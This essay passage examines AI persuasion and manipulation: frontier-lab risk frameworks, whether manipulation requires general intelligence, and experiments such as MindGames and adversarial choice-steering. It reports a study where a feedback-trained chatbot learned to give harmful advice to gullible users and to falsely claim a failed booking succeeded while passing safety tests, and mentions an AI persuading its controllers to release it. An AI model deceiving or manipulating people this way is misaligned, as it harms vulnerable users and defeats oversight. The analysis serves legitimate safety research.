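For most of the other accounts, it matters why the number of claims has an effect. If she is convinced by one of the 37 claims, that the charge would pay for a bus to her daughter's school, the chatbot has given her a reason. If she is convinced only by the length of the list, the chatbot has exploited a mental shortcut. The shortcut is often sensible with people, since someone who can give many good arguments has usually thought about the subject. But the same chatbot could have produced 37 claims against the charge, so she can't work out which side is right from the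 number of claims.

One could test this by sending her the same claims over a week, with sources and corrections, and seeing whether she still changes her mind. The results from the slowed AI partly answer the question. It made about a third as many claims and left people a minute and a half between messages, yet it kept roughly 10 of the unrestricted AI's 14 points, so most of the effect doesn't seem to depend on flooding people. The later survey is weak evidence for the same conclusion, because opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' did.

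Even so, a company that knows its chatbot gets many facts wrong, and still tells it to give as many facts as possible, is relying on customers not to check them. That looks like manipulation by the company, whether or not the chatbot itself is manipulating anyone.

### Where developers draw the line

AI developers need to decide when a model is persuasive enough to require special precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level applies to models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

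Outperforming humans is not part of the definition. A model could out-argue world champion debaters about road charges without reaching this level. Yet one no better than an average canvasser might reach it if someone could use it on a whole electorate. The level covers only misuse by people, so an AI that persuaded the people controlling it to release it would fall under the company's separate rules on misalignment.

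Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, except for low-risk releases such as to a few trusted testers. It sets an "alert threshold" to warn that a model may be near the critical level. If a model reaches this threshold, the company assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually means safeguards. If the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold instead. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little outside accountability. The 2026 version added lower levels for some other risks but not for manipulation, and Google DeepMind (2026) still calls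 the manipulation level "exploratory".

OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, had included persuasion as one of four tracked categories, with a scale from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

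thezvi objects that persuasion isn't even on OpenAI's list of risks for further research. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) found the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it said in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model. It doesn't appear to have restored persuasion as a tracked category.

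The argument that persuasion is hard to measure has weakened since 2025, because researchers have compared six models with world-class debaters, although manipulation remains much harder to measure. OpenAI has a better argument in the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, since most of AI's effect on opinions had disappeared within ten months. But a person can vote, sign a contract or hand over her savings while the effect lasts, and she can't always undo that when she changes her mind back.

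## Whether superhuman manipulation requires general intelligence

The language models that beat the debaters can also write software and translate contracts, so we can't infer from their victory whether a system that could do nothing but persuade would have won. The sceptical commenter of 2014 couldn't decide whether such a system was possible, and Bostrom leaned towards thinking it wasn't.

### The argument that it does

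One way to argue for Bostrom's view is this:

1. To manipulate any person in any situation, a system has to predict how that person would respond to any message it might send.
2. It can predict this only if it knows a great deal about people and the world.
3. A system that knows that much is generally intelligent, or nearly so.
4. So a system that can manipulate any person in any situation is generally intelligent, or nearly so.

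Suppose a system is used to persuade a retired fisherman to sell his boat. Mentioning his grandchildren might help, unless he and his son have stopped speaking. Mentioning a new harbour fee might persuade him, or it might make him so angry with the council that he keeps the boat out of spite. To predict the effect of each message, the system needs some knowledge of families, boats and local politics, and it can't determine beforehand which of these will matter.

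The argument covers only a system that could manipulate anybody, which is the highest threshold for superhuman persuasion. A chatbot needs no information about boats to outsell an energy company's best salespeople. The argument could even be called circular, because it defines the task as general and then concludes that the system must be general. But many people who worry about superhuman manipulation imagine a machine that nobody could resist, so the argument's steps are worth checking.

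Most manipulators need less predictive ability than the claim about prediction requires. A fraudster needs only one story that works, so he doesn't have to know how his victim would respond to every possible story. If he can choose his victims, he can tell the same story to a thousand people and wait for someone to reply.

### Steering choices with a tiny model

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steer people's choices in simple computer games. The programs used only data on how earlier players had behaved in the game and, in two of the three games, how the current player was behaving. The work is an early demonstration that a machine can influence people while knowing almost nothing about them.

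The researchers trained a small neural network on the choices of several hundred people who had played an ordinary version of each game. The network learned to predict a player's next choice from what had happened so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. The adversary practised on the network because it needed far more practice than human players could have given it. Finally, it played against new people online.

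In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, whenever their choice paid off. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay. It had to make each square pay exactly 25 times, but its goal was to get people to prefer one of them. The 157 players chose that square 70 per cent of the time, though equal rewards might have suggested 50. The adversary made the target square pay early on, until a player had settled on it. It then used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square and see them.

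Another game tested self-control. People had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and in this game it received no information about the person playing. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The last game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and could hand over any part of it. The adversary received three times that amount and decided how much to give back. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and gave nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a program that repaid at random. Another version learned to even out the two sides' earnings, so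 the method can also be used to make outcomes fairer.

Confidence tricksters work in much the same way as the greedy version, but they presumably know what trust is. The network that stood in for human players in this game had only three cells, or processing units, and the largest network had ten, according to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues.

So manipulating someone may require prediction but not broad knowledge, at least in a game that allows only a few moves. The experiments don't show that the adversary was superhuman, because no human attempted the same task. The players also had little reason to be careful, since they earned 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent at a time in two of the games.

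The adversary's skill was also narrow, and transferred poorly to a different kind of player of the same game. In simulations of the game with the squares, the adversary trained on a model of humans got a simple learning algorithm to choose the target 55.2 per cent of the time. An adversary trained on that algorithm managed 73.4 per cent, but did badly against the model of humans.

Dezfouli and colleagues also mention a problem that supports the other side of the argument. An adversary pushes people into situations that seldom arise in ordinary play, where the network has little data and may predict badly. A manipulator outside the laboratory would have the same problem. The casino can learn a lot from its records about what Anna does after a quarrel, but very little about what she would do if its chat host claimed to be her brother.

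### A chatbot that learnt whom to mislead

Feedback can also shape a language model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They trained it further to get a thumbs-up from simulated users, played by other language models, but never told it to manipulate anybody.

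In one setting, users asked for help with a problem such as the temptation to take drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice. A few, who were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2 per cent of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them to do harmful things while advising everyone else properly. It still singled them out when their descriptions no longer said they were gullible.

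Some common safety tests did not detect the change. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests for toxic language and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

In another setting, the model had to book a ticket with software that failed, and users couldn't see the failure. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the first model learned by trial and error to discourage people from taking the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

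When the researchers let a trained model write down its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. This doesn't settle whether the model had anything like a plan, because its written reasoning may not show how it reaches its answers.

The study is good evidence that nobody has to intend or design a search for weak points, but much weaker evidence against the need for broad knowledge. Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, which is presumably why it could recognise a dependent person from a few sentences. A network with ten cells could not have done so. The thumbs-up feedback shaped how the model used this knowledge, much as a reward model did in the large British experiment on political persuasion.

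The users were simulated too. The researchers say their result requires only that a small minority of real people give this kind of feedback, which seems plausible. But a language model playing a gullible user may be gullible in ways that are unusually easy for another language model to learn.

### Where feedback runs out

Trial and error works when a system can make many attempts and gets quick feedback on each one. The casino sends offers to thousands of customers and can see within an hour whether each one has deposited money. Someone who wants a particular chief executive to approve a takeover has one target, and may wait a year to find out whether an approach worked.

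The number of possible conversations also grows very quickly with length. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system can choose among ten remarks at each of five points in a conversation. That makes 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences. Testing each one on 100 people would take ten million conversations.

A system can avoid most of this work by assuming that similar remarks have similar effects, or by practising on simulated people, as Dezfouli's adversary did. These shortcuts depend on how well the system judges similarity and how accurately the simulation models people. A simulation that could stand in for any person in any situation would need to include details such as the fisherman's quarrel with his son and the politics of the harbour. The broad knowledge that the argument requires would still be needed, but it might be in the simulation rather than in the program that chose the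 messages.

This is a fairly strong defence of the argument as stated. It is less useful for judging whether narrow systems are dangerous, because many harmful aims resemble the casino's.

### Planning around what someone believes

If manipulation requires broad knowledge of people, theory of mind should be an important part of that knowledge. In the usual test, a child hears a story in which Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look. Language models can pass such tests, but so could anything that follows the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A manipulator also has to use what it knows about someone's beliefs to change what that person does.

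*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames to test this. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals, four of which the target doesn't know. The target here is a program that always chooses the proposal that best fits its values and the facts it has. It answers questions truthfully but gives no information unless asked.

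The persuader must not lie, but telling the target everything doesn't work. Suppose the proposals concern AI policy, and the target dislikes fast development and likes public trust in AI. The target initially favours proposal C, but the persuader wants it to choose A. If the persuader reveals that A would slow development and C would speed it up, the target switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals that B would slow development and raise public trust, the target chooses B instead.

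Two of the nine facts are therefore necessary, two ruin the attempt and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

$$\frac{7^n - 2\cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

There are 9ⁿ possible sequences of n facts, and 7ⁿ of them avoid both ruinous facts. Subtracting 6ⁿ twice removes the sequences that lack either of the necessary facts, but it subtracts those that lack both twice, so 5ⁿ is added back. As a share of all 9ⁿ sequences, the result is highest at six facts, at 7.5 per cent, and falls to about 3.4 per cent at twelve. Flooding people with claims seems to have worked well on the public in the contest with expert persuaders, but it is a mistake in this game.

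In one version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 per cent of its games in this version, and humans won 22 per cent. In the other version, the persuader had to find these things out by asking. Humans won 29 per cent, 11 points more than o1-preview, which did not reliably beat the 10 per cent that the researchers counted as chance. The model often failed to ask what the target knew and wanted, and its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for humans.

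The researchers also tried a version that made the model choose explicitly, on every turn, between asking and telling, and it won 80 per cent of only 20 games. It seems that o1-preview could both collect the information and use it once asking was listed as an option, so the earlier result may not mean that it had no idea that other minds differ from its own. A developer could easily add such a menu to a sales chatbot. Adding one for the fisherman is harder, because somebody would first have to know that his son was worth asking about.

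People also scored low. Some won every game they played and others never won, perhaps because many found the instructions difficult. If this game measures what a manipulator needs, many people lack it.

### The same game with human targets

Because a program that gives no information unprompted is not much like a person, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with o3, a later OpenAI model, and replaced the program with people in two further experiments. The targets acted on values the researchers had assigned to them in one experiment and on their own values in the other.

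| Target | Humans, beliefs hidden | o3, beliefs hidden | Humans, beliefs shown | o3, beliefs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 failed just as o1-preview had. It did ask questions, but it also revealed 5.3 facts per game on average. Choosing five facts at random would have won 7.4 per cent of the time, so o3's questions seem not to have helped.

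When persuading people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, though its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the target's beliefs. When values were assigned and beliefs were hidden, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or wishes only 0.4 times per game on average. It revealed 4.4 facts per game, more than twice as many as the human persuaders did.

People made this easier than the program had. They said what they wanted without being asked. If two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck with its first choice, whereas a person may have gone along with the persuader because they had nothing to lose. Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen if it had heard the same facts as the people who were assigned values. When beliefs were hidden, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2 per cent of games, whether the persuader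 was human or o3.

Much of o3's success in that experiment may have been innocent. Judged by the values they had been given, people never did worse than the program would have done, and did better in 19 per cent of the games. The experiment with people's own values left more room to change what people cared about. In one conversation, o3 appears to have argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

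The results with people are uncertain. The researchers had to discard more than half of the games, usually because the target had not started with the choice that suited their values, and the 94 per cent figure comes from 18 games. The model's failure against the program is more certain, but the cause is unclear. The model might have trouble with beliefs, with planning several steps ahead, or with a partner who gives it so little to work with. o3 dates from April 2025, and a newer model might do better. More generally, existing evidence suggests that language models still infer mental states with limited stability and reliability, according to *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026).

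If the pattern holds, a system can persuade most people without working out what they believe, because most people are helpful and say what they think. A defender of the argument can reply that "any person" includes guarded people. A negotiator who reveals nothing is rather like the program, and so is someone whose job is keeping an AI confined and who has been warned about its tricks. Moore and colleagues expect that humans may do better than models like o3 at persuading people who think carefully about what they hear.

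### What counts as general or narrow

A system with broad knowledge isn't necessarily generally intelligent, even if manipulating anybody takes such knowledge. An encyclopaedia contains a lot of knowledge but can't use it. General intelligence also takes reasoning and planning. In MindGames, o3 could explain all of the proposals but still lost to the program because it told the program too much.

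Calling o3 narrow would be just as odd, since a language model can discuss road charges, write a sonnet and correct a spreadsheet. These models seem to fall in the large gap between "narrow" and "general". Because the argument includes the words "or nearly so", its defender can count all of them as fitting the conclusion, but this makes the conclusion much less informative.

It may be more useful to ask which other abilities come with the ability to manipulate. Precautions against hacking or strategic planning would help with manipulation only if the same systems had all three abilities. In MindGames, o1-preview was far better than humans at choosing what to say when it already knew the target's mental state, but worse at finding that out. If a system can be better than humans at one of two such closely related skills and worse at the other, the same can surely be true of persuasion and military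 strategy.

Small models tuned for persuasion look like better candidates for narrow systems. One is the 8-billion-parameter model from the British experiment. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tuned a model of the same size in stages. They tested it on 835 Americans, who read texts about ten political questions, personalised from their profiles. They compared the model with GPT-4 and a neutral text.

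The researchers first trained the model on web pages about conspiracy theories, because otherwise it refused to write more persuasively. They then trained it on pairs of claims and arguments, which increased the change in people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage alone. A third stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, added almost nothing. The effects depended on people's initial attitudes. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral one, which is surprising given its results in other experiments, so one should be careful about generalising from this experiment.

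The model's last two stages of training dealt only with persuasion. But it began as Llama 3.1, which had already learned from a large part of the internet, and the later training presumably drew on that knowledge. The tuned model is therefore more like a human specialist, who also has general knowledge, than like Dezfouli's adversary.

None of these studies included a persuader trained only on persuasive texts, so they can't show how much persuasiveness is lost without the broad training. One could instead give a simple program a file of good factual claims about the ten proposals in the contest with experts, and have it pick whichever claim best matches the last message. If it persuaded people almost as well as the full models, broad knowledge would matter mainly because it saves someone from having to write the file. If it did badly as soon as people raised an unexpected point, that would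 support the argument that persuasion needs broad training.

### Short tests and long campaigns

A defender of the argument can also point out that the narrow successes are small. Dezfouli's players risked cents, the simulated users in the feedback experiments had conversations of one or two exchanges, and nobody in either study gave up something they badly wanted to keep.

Suppose instead that someone spends two years trying to get a new chemical plant approved. She has to win over the mayor, keep two scientists from comparing notes, and explain away a leaked email. Halfway through, an election replaces the mayor. She can't practise this thousands of times, and a message that pleases one person today may contradict what she told another last spring. It is hard to see how a system could manage all this without something very like general intelligence.

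Some experimental evidence supports the idea that a task's length is a difficulty in itself. When Williams and colleagues tried to train their models over up to ten steps, the training became unstable and produced no more harmful behaviour than training over one or two. They attribute this to the training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer tasks improve.

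But the adversary in the trust game did look ahead over ten rounds, and gave up money early to gain more later. Chess programs, which can only play chess, also plan many moves ahead. In both games, the rules and the possible moves never change. So the chemical plant may be difficult less because of its two years than because nobody can list beforehand what might happen.

A system can also affect someone over a long period without planning far ahead. Suppose a companion app finds a way each evening to keep a woman talking for another ten minutes. If she stays in every evening as a result, she may have lost most of her friends by the end of the year. Such a system needs only to repeat what worked the day before. It would fail at anything that required it to accept less of her time at first, such as encouraging her to go out for a month so that she would trust its advice about money.

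People can also do the planning. The casino's marketing manager decides whom to approach and what the casino can legally offer, while a narrow program picks the hour to make each offer. Together they may manipulate gamblers better than any manager could alone, although the program has no general intelligence and the manager has only ordinary intelligence. The argument is about what a machine needs if it works alone, so it doesn't apply to this combination.

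### Kokotajlo's case for worrying earlier

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, argued that persuasion tools could become dangerous well before general AI. He denied that persuasion is as hard as building a general AI. Most of the tools he had in mind already existed in a weak form, and he saw no reason they couldn't keep improving.

His examples included programs that analyse audiences and test messages on them, feeds that choose what people read, and chatbots that companies train to hold users' attention and later retrain to persuade. Another was a "coach", which would have complete information about the target and advise a human persuader on what to say. He thought a program not intelligent enough to hold a good conversation might still make a good coach, because it would only have to predict reactions and suggest remarks.

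He gave several reasons to expect progress. Some strategies work only after a lot of refinement on a particular kind of person, and no human has the time or data for this, but a system with records of millions of conversations might. Such a system would also learn from its results much faster than past propagandists could. He thought even imperfect tools would matter a great deal, such as a program that made ideas spread 10 per cent better or a coach that made requests 30 per cent more likely to succeed.

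Kokotajlo's main worry was that ideological movements would use the tools on their own members as well as on outsiders, making society worse at noticing and solving problems, including those posed by AI itself. He thought the critical moment was when it becomes too late to prevent a disaster, and that bad collective reasoning could bring that moment forward. He called all this speculation. He expected the tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, and gave only a 5 per cent chance that the issue was more important than making AI systems pursue the right goals.

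One reader replied that the misuse of earlier media, such as writing and radio, seemed to have declined as more people took part. Kokotajlo wasn't optimistic that the same would happen with social media, since almost everyone was already on it.

He and Bostrom are mostly talking about different levels of skill, so they disagree less than they seem to. A coach that improves requests by 30 per cent is far from able to manipulate any given person into any given action. A reader could accept the four-step argument and still share all of Kokotajlo's worries.

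His forecast has held up fairly well so far, because chatbots have become good persuaders and most people would hesitate to call them general AI. But they improved by becoming broader, and the systems that beat the debaters were not specialised tools developed from the audience analyser. Their progress supports his claim that strong persuasion can come before full general intelligence, but it is little evidence of whether a narrow system could be as persuasive.

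### Four tasks

How much intelligence manipulation requires depends heavily on the task. The four below run from the most closed to the most open.

| Task | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **One choice**, such as whether to take a free bet | Predicting responses to a few fixed options, many attempts, and a result that is quick to measure | Narrow programs can do this for tiny stakes. Dezfouli and colleagues raised target choices to 70 per cent, but did not compare their program with human manipulators. |
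| **One conversation** with a stranger | Fluent language, wide knowledge and some sense of the other person; with a guarded person, also knowing what to ask | Models with broad training have beaten expert persuaders by text. Small tuned models can be persuasive too, but they also start from broad training. o3 did no better than chance against the program that volunteered nothing in the game by Moore and colleagues. |
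| **A long relationship** | Memory, consistency, adapting to changes in someone's life, and sometimes accepting a loss now for a gain later | Users of companion apps describe guilt, jealousy and threats. The simulated conversations of Williams and colleagues lasted one or two exchanges, and none of the experiments compares AI with humans over months. |
| **A campaign across institutions** | Planning over months or years, knowing who relies on whom, keeping different stories consistent, and recovering when something goes wrong | None of the experiments tests this. Failures at asking the right questions and at training over ten steps suggest that the systems of 2024 and 2025 would have struggled, but they don't show what later systems can do. |
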